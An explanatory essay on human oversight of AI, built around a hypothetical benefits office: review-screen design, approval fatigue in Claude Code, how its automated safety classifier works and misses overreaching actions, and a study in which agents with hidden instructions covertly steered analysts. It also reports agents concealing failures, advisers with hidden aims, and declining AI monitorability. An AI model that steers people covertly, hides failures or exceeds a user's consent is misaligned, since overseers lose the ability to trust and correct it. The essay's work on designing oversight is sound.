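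Showing several options instead of one recommendation, to stop the reviewer from fixing on the first, does not expose a mistake that all the options share. In the meal experiment, the explanations listed four replacements, but when the AI had missed the rice, all four were for the wrong ingredient. Benefits software that offers "refuse", "refuse and recover the overpayment" and "suspend" would have the same fault, because all three depend on the same reading of the March payment. It would be better to show the strongest case for the opposite result, such as "grant, if the March payment includes arrears". Buçinca and colleagues mention a similar technique from other fields, which is to ask the person to rule out an alternative explicitly. However, a plausible case for the wrong answer can lead a caseworker to abandon the right one, so the software should show the opposing case only on claims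 where she and the software already disagree.

### Time, workload and incentives

Nobody can check a file in 90 seconds if it takes nine minutes, but having enough time doesn't guarantee a good review. The doctors in the first Qazi trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and forcing people to slow down did not help in the experiments on rare targets. Extra time is worth paying for if the caseworker has something specific to do with it, such as finding the document behind each income figure.

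Studies of workload have found that competing tasks encourage complacency, which is a reason to give reviewers nothing else to do. But vigilance also declines during long spells of pure checking, and people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another tire in the same way. The office can address both problems by alternating an hour of review, without a telephone, with an hour of different work.

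Incentives often favour agreement. In the benefits office, accepting a refusal takes one click, while overriding it means filling in a four-minute form. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI system are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If that becomes widely known, hospitals will find it harder to persuade doctors that they are free to override the system.

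Rewards can also encourage reviewers to look for errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for finding targets weakens their tendency to miss rare ones. But the office should not pay caseworkers for each override, because they could then earn more by rejecting sound recommendations. It should judge them on whether their decisions were right, using claims that someone else has also decided independently.

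Training is still worth including, despite its poor record. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, people who had encountered system errors during training checked more carefully afterwards. Trainee caseworkers should therefore work through claims that the software got wrong, including the arrears case, rather than only being told that errors occur. This can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

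### Rejecting good advice

In the meal experiment, the forcing designs may also have led people to miss some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants using these designs spotted the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. That would explain why catching more mistakes brought no overall gain.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the best use of it. This is compatible with automation bias, because a caseworker who struggles to tell wrong refusals from correct ones can accept some that are wrong and also overrule some that are correct.

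*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, measured both failures. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. That is a false override rate of about 17% and, if every rejection of a wrong recommendation led to the right answer, a catch rate of 50%. By the break-even formula, reviewers with these rates reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than 25% of the time.

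People can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors without access. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The scores don't show whether doctors rejected the model's answers or never asked it the right questions. Models have improved greatly since then, so people now lose more by failing to use their advice.

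### One review screen and one shift

The following specification for the benefits office covers the 1,000 least certain claims each month and a random sample of 200 from the rest, mixed in one queue so that caseworkers can't tell which are which. Nobody has tested this combination, and the times are assumptions that the office would have to check.

1. The screen opens on the original documents, with those that the software's summary did not use at the top. The employer's letter is therefore the first thing the caseworker sees. The summary, the recommendation and the red risk mark stay hidden.
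2. She enters the income for the month in question, selects the document that supports it and records a provisional decision. The screen saves this answer, and the software never receives it.
3. The recommendation appears, with the software's income figure next to hers and a link to its source. If the two decisions and the two figures agree, she confirms and moves on.
4. If they differ, the screen shows exactly where, along with the best case for each result. She can keep her decision or change it, and either choice takes one sentence of explanation.
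5. If she gives up her first decision in favour of the software's, the claim goes to a second caseworker, who reads the file before seeing either answer.
6. She can reopen any claim until the letters go out at the end of the day.

The fifth step is there because of the heart-sound study, and it will sometimes delay a caseworker who has rightly changed her mind. The office could drop the step when the sum is small and keep it when a refusal might make someone lose their home.

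A caseworker spends twelve minutes on each claim, nine on the file and three on recording and comparing. Caseworkers review five claims an hour in four separate one-hour sessions, with no telephone and no other queue open. The other three hours of their seven-hour day go to calls with claimants and employers, second readings and breaks. At 20 claims a day and 20 working days a month, three caseworkers can review all 1,200 claims. About a quarter of those claims, or five per caseworker per day, will contain an error, so finding one is an ordinary part of the job.

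The supervisor sets no target for claims closed or for the override rate. When someone is ill, the office brings in cover or lets claims wait rather than shorten the twelve minutes.

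## Overseeing agents that take many actions

The review screen suits software that produces one recommendation per claim, but an AI agent takes a long series of steps. Suppose the income limit for housing support changes and a caseworker asks an agent to reassess 400 current claims. The agent opens documents, searches tax records, recalculates incomes, updates files and drafts letters. At 15 actions a claim, that makes 6,000 actions. If the caseworker spent ten seconds approving each one, she would need nearly 17 hours, and ten seconds is too short to check a calculation.

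The caseworker also has an interest in approving the agent's actions, because she wants the reassessment finished and each approval brings that closer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing side effects. They recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output.

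Reviewers who check individual later steps can also miss a wrong choice the agent made early on. For example, the agent has to decide near the start whether a payment counts in the month the employer paid it or in the months the claimant earned it. If it uses the month of payment, a claimant who receives three months of back pay at once loses support, even though the thousands of later steps that apply this choice may all be calculated correctly.

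### Approving commands one at a time

The best evidence on step-by-step approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these permission requests with an automated check for most individual and team users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed,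 so approving the request did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Readers can calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped from the published counts.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
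|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the check missed. They might do better if the check handled routine requests and left them only a few to review, since people blocked more at the start of a session.

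Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want agents that run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no code or customers to lose, and an engineer looking after a live database might read more carefully. Hasty testers get through more requests than careful ones, which may explain part of the decline over a session. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often professionals catch dangerous commands at work. Still, a gap of 75 points is too large for unmotivated testers alone to explain, and the decline is consistent with earlier research on long spells of checking.

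In real use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most commands are safe, so even careful users would approve most requests. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. Still, the contrast suggests that people form opinions about plans.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, so for them the automated check did not replace human review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

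Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that experienced users let Claude Code act without approving each action more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more. They have moved from approving actions beforehand (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when they see a reason to (being "on the loop"). This may be a sensible use of attention, but the finding doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Experience may also not explain the whole difference, because people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up on it.

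### What an automated check can and cannot judge

The check lets the agent read and search files without examination. It also lets through edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

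In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. At those rates, if 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the check stops about eight of them and blocks about 40 harmless ones. The check is worth having even though it would be a bad reviewer by the break-even formula, because a wrongly blocked action usually means one retry, while a wrongly allowed one can delete a database.

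In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Such errors are hard to fix with a better list of dangerous commands. Anthropic accepts that relying on the classifier may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

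The check also did better in a separate comparison of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Who settles the judgement calls

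If software checks the commands, people can concentrate on what the agent should do and how. People and agents already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. According to the blog Sensemaker, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

But a person can make a planning decision and still take the answer from the agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study of October 2026, tested this with 50 analysts trained in estimating cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended extending the programme or ending it. On the way they had to make four choices between defensible options:

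- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' levels of output or their changes over time;
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled;
- whether to weight farms by production or count them equally.

For each choice and for the final recommendation, the agent had a hidden instruction to favour one option, picked by a coin flip. It was also instructed to stay honest about the data and to give way if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

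Its direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Favouring one recommendation raised the share of analysts who chose it by 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% before extending the programme, and the choice of measure and method affects whether the estimate reaches that level. In an analysis not planned in advance, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

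This differs from the usual automation bias because neither option was wrong. A high catch rate would offer no protection, since there was no error to catch. The analysts had formal authority over every choice, but much of the real influence on what they chose came from a coin flip.

They also gave little sign of having noticed the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues report that 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor who read these justifications would take them for independent judgements.

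Timing explains part of the agent's influence. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, in 77% of decisions the agent's preference appeared before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Having a view first offered only limited protection, since analysts who had one switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

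Unlike most agents, those in the study had instructions to take sides. The study used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But ordinary agents also favour some options. Without any instruction, the agent settled on the same five in 91% of runs. If every benefits office in a country used the same agent, they might all treat arrears the same way without anyone having decided that they should.

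Removing the agent would also do harm, because it made the checkable part of the work much better even as it steered the part that nobody could check. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

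Asking users whether an agent was helpful doesn't reveal such steering, even when it harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a separate experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, such as a product with a subscription that was hard to leave. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 points in financial decisions, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. The conversations were about personal choices, so the effect may be larger or smaller in professional work.

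### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so the problem grows with use. To supervise an agent, a person needs to stay attentive, follow what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. As the agent takes over more of the work, she gets less practice at all of this and turns to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes. She is then least prepared when the agent fails in some unusual way, which is when she is most needed. Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial automation in 1983.

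The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people's attention fades while they approve a stream of actions, which the fall from 17% to 5% in the August study supports. The second is that people who oversee agents lose lasting skill. Only tests of people working without AI can settle the second claim, because a tired tester may recover fully by the next morning.

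One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. They argue that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This reply is only partly convincing. Experienced users who approve less and interrupt more do seem to be adapting, although nobody has shown that they catch more mistakes.

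Better explanations and logs would help, but they would not solve the problem. A tired person doesn't read explanations closely, and an explanation can itself be wrong. Better logs also don't shorten long shifts or give reviewers relevant knowledge they lack.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training AI on tired people's approval could make matters worse.

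Their position allows software to handle routine approvals. They recommend automating checks that don't require judgement and reserving people's attention for decisions that do.

### Goals, plans and irreversible steps

These findings favour having people judge goals, plans and irreversible steps while automated checks handle routine actions. People are bad at reading individual commands, and reviewing them uses up attention that could go to plans, which contain the choices that shape later actions.

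| What needs checking | In the benefits office | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and its limits | Reassess 400 claims under the new income limit, without contacting employers | The caseworker writes them and a manager approves them |
| Choices that affect many claims | The month in which arrears count as income | A person decides, after reading the case for each option |
| Routine steps that staff can undo | Opening files, adding up payments, drafting letters | Software checks each step, and staff check a sample of finished claims |
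| Irreversible steps | Sending a letter that stops someone's support | A caseworker approves each one from the full file |
| Steps outside the task | Deleting records or changing the agent's own permissions | The system blocks them |

Whether this is practical depends on the number of irreversible steps. The software company Cosmic, citing Anthropic's February research, reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 48 of the 6,000 actions would be irreversible. If those were all letters stopping support, a caseworker could read each file for nine minutes and finish in a little over seven hours, less than half the time she would need to glance at every action. The office should decide for itself what counts as irreversible, because a claimant who loses support may be evicted, and repaying the money later doesn't undo that.

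The review of an agent's plan needs to be designed as carefully as the review of a recommendation. Nobody has measured how often people catch errors planted in an agent's plan, and the analysts were most easily swayed on the kind of choice a plan contains. A plan that reads "calculate monthly income from payslips" also hides the question about arrears. The agent should list such choices separately, with the best argument for each option and the number of claims that would be decided differently. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) similarly suggests giving an agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The office's policy team should set the rule about arrears, since it shouldn't depend on one caseworker's preference.

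Long tasks also need stopping points. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, but they completed less of the test. The study is too small to do more than suggest a pattern, but the benefits office could copy the experts by having the agent reassess 20 claims and then wait while a caseworker checks them against the files. The caseworker would then catch a misreading of arrears before it affected the other 380 claims.

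### What can still go wrong

Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that agents can report success while concealing a failure, for example by inventing a file they could not find. The office should therefore compare the plan with the system's own log of actions and never rely on the agent's summary. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, recommends similar checks for research, including which methods the agent used, which files it opened, and whether someone else can reproduce the result.

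Automated checks are also poor at detecting what an agent fails to do. If the agent never opens the employer's letter, there is no dangerous action to block. A reviewer who reads the files behind the 48 letters would find the omission where it leads to a refusal, but an underpayment among the other 352 claims would be found only in the random sample or on appeal.

Software that monitors agents may become less reliable as the agents improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

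For that reason, the office should also limit what the agent can do. If the agent can write only to a copy of the claims database and has no access to the system that sends letters, an action that both the check and the caseworker miss can't stop anyone's support. Anthropic notes that this isolation takes work to maintain because every new task may need new access. The office would have to set up each kind of access in advance, and a caseworker would have to release the letters.

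## Finding out whether AI assistance erodes expert skill

A caseworker who oversees an AI agent gets less practice at the work she has to check. Bainbridge traced the same problem in industrial plants to the way engineers divide up the work. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are often the hardest, and people no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for those tasks.

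Bainbridge describes an operator who has to take over a process after a long spell of only watching it. A practised operator brings the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own last correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack them. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice.

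The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how quickly experts lose skill when AI helps them, and how much they lose.

### Skill, awareness and effort

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of unaided practice. When an expert does worse without AI, deskilling is only one possible cause. She may still have the skill but have lost track of the situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from automation in an emergency doesn't have that time. The expert may also have both the skill and the facts but be trying less hard.

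| Cause | In the benefits office | How to test for it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | The caseworker can no longer work out which months a back payment covers | Give her a full file, plenty of time and a good reason to try | Unaided practice |
| Loss of situation awareness | She knows the rules but not what the agent has already changed on this claim | Compare her decisions just after taking over with those she makes once she has caught up | Handover notes and time to read them |
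| Reduced effort | She could find the error but skims the file | See whether her accuracy recovers when more depends on it | Changes to workload, incentives or the screen |

All three can produce the same drop in accuracy, so a study that records only the drop can't show which remedy to buy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study which estimated that each one-percentage-point rise in this rate corresponds to a 3% lower risk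 of cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the centres introduced it with examinations done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

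The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change per examination.

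On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the software. A hospital that compared only AI days with AI-free days would miss this and conclude that the software added about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI on some patients in randomised trials could have made doctors worse on the others, which would have inflated the reported benefit. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 44 such trials, in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Nobody knows how much of that gap, if any, comes from doctors getting worse without AI.

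To show that the software caused a change in performance, a before-and-after comparison has to rule out everything else that changed at about the same time, and in Poland a good deal did. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Doctors may also have worked faster because they had more patients, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which would be expected if those starting rates were partly luck. Including doctors at similar centres without AI would have helped to separate the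 effect of the suspension from that of the software, because the suspension would have affected them too.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to spot a growth. They were also still using AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for marks on the screen might keep doing so on days without AI.

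The researchers later called the work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). That is fair for a single uncontrolled comparison, but the fall was large enough to make the hypothesis worth testing.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Doctors judged the size by eye against an instrument, and a polyp could count without a laboratory confirming its type.

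| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but the trial did not show that any of the gain lasted. It is also weak evidence on whether they lost any skill, because they were still learning throughout and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

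The two studies appear to conflict on experienced doctors, but they differed in conditions and measures. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, as the steady number of advanced ones suggests, much of the same loss might not show up in the Norwegian count of polyps of at least 5 mm. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

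For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, at least for larger polyps, but it can't exclude a loss of five percentage points.

A third study suggests the same as the Norwegian one. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill, and here too the researchers needed to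 compare the doctors' rates without AI with those of colleagues who never had it.

If the loss is temporary, that is more reassuring for a hospital that plans to stop using its AI software than for one that uses it every day and expects its doctors to manage when it fails. Like the Polish doctors, they will be working without AI one morning after using it all week.

### Which skills pilots kept

Aviation has a longer history of automation, and its evidence suggests that some skills last much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each.

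The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. With the autopilot and its on-screen guidance switched off, they strayed from 13 of 144 course, speed and altitude targets on arrival, compared with 5 of 144 under full automation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots practised flying this way at least sometimes.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing that followed without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. They failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, though nearly all still remembered the procedure for tuning the beacons. This makes skill and situation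 awareness harder to separate, because pilots have to practise keeping track of a flight.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit to find the cause. All five drifted off their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had navigated before they used automation, so they could not measure a decline directly. In an older experiment they describe, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) could, because they trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered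 more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the flight attentively may preserve the skill, or better navigators may just be more attentive.

The skills that fade fastest are unfortunately the ones that oversight needs. A caseworker may still be able to add up payslips years after she last had to. She will probably lose sooner the ability to suspect that a large March payment is really three months' arrears, and to know which letter would settle the question, because that is a diagnostic skill, like a pilot's ability to recognise a faulty altimeter.

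### An accounting firm without its software

A whole organisation can lose the ability to do a task without anyone noticing. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a company whose software had for years automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. When managers replaced it with less automated software, the accountants found that they could not do the work. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

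Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a vicious circle. As people rely more on the software, they pay less attention to what it does, stop keeping their own knowledge up to date and check its output less closely. They then understand the task less, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. One accountant recalled that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". While the software ran, the accounts were still produced, so neither the accountants nor their managers had any sign that skill had been lost.

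A single case can't show how often this happens, and nobody had tested the accountants before they began using the software. But the case gives good reason not to rely on staff's own judgment of whether they could still do the job.

### Ten to fifteen minutes of AI help

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other causes, but most so far have used simple tasks and short exposure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

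| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version excluded people who could not solve basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. The second version screened everyone before the chatbot appeared, so its estimate of the gap is better than the first. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

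In the second version, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When these participants later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

The AI group's results suggest reduced effort more than lost skill. Adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, and the group gave up more readily than the others, though it had also missed some practice that the others got. Participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, so a professional whose decision affects a claimant's housing has much more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

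Longer exposure has had lasting effects on people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, in which those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. These students failed to acquire a skill, which is a different problem from an expert losing one.

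No study has yet compared experienced professionals who used AI for months with a randomly chosen group of their peers who never had it. Good evidence shows that people can do worse shortly after AI help ends, but the evidence on how much skill experts permanently lose is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* reaches a similar conclusion about doctors.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Few people regret the loss of some skills, such as accountants' long division. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that what happened in Poland is better described as "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate less on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues likewise accept that people have to let obsolete skills go, because maintaining them takes time from learning more useful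 ones.

This argument works if the AI is reliable and nobody needs the old skill any more, but it fails when people must still catch the AI's errors or take over from it. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise say that reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution does not preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that erosion is a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand.

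Offices often justify the software by its reliability, let staff stop practising the skill for the same reason, and then name those staff as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. An office that relies on people to correct those mistakes can't call their skill obsolete. If it believes the skill is obsolete, it should take the reviewer out of its safety case and find another check.

Whether losing a skill matters can differ between parts of one job. The benefits office can let caseworkers forget how to total a year of payslips by hand, because a second program can check the arithmetic. If the software goes down for a day, claims can wait, so the office may not need staff who can process the full volume unaided. But it needs people who can tell when a payment covers arrears, as long as its plan for catching wrongful refusals depends on them. It also needs them to hear appeals and to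 judge whether the supplier's next version of the software is any good.

### Measuring skill loss

An organisation should record how well its staff work without AI before it installs the software, because it can't collect this baseline later. In the benefits office, ten caseworkers could each decide 60 closed claims for which a panel has already agreed the right answers. They would work from the full files, without AI and at their normal pace, which would take each of them nine hours at nine minutes a file. The office should record the kinds of mistake they make as well as the total, because their skill at judging arrears may decline even if their arithmetic doesn't.

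A year later the same caseworkers decide another 60 claims each. Before the first test, the office prepares two sets of claims of similar difficulty. Half the staff start with one set and half with the other, and they swap for the second test, so nobody sees a claim twice and an unusually hard set doesn't distort the result. If they made 48 errors in 600 claims the first time (8%) and 72 the second time (12%), the rise is larger than chance would usually produce. A change in any one caseworker's result, perhaps from five errors to seven, could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues had the same difficulty with individual doctors.

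The office also needs a comparison group, or it will repeat the weakness of the Polish study. Wang and Baiocchi define the "skilling effect" as the difference between two groups measured at the same time:

skilling effect = result without AI, after using it − result without AI, never having had it

One recommended design is to randomly assign some people to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at staggered dates. A simpler version is to give the software to ten caseworkers now and another ten in a year, choosing the groups at random. Suppose the first group's unaided error rate rises from 8% to 12%, but the waiting group's also rises, from 8% to 10%, because the benefit rules have become more complicated. The software then accounts for about two points of the first group's increase, whereas a before-and-after comparison would have attributed all four to it.

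The office would need nearly 4,000 test claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference, so small offices would have to pool their results. With 600 claims in each group, a test could find "no significant loss" even if the real loss were large enough to worry about.

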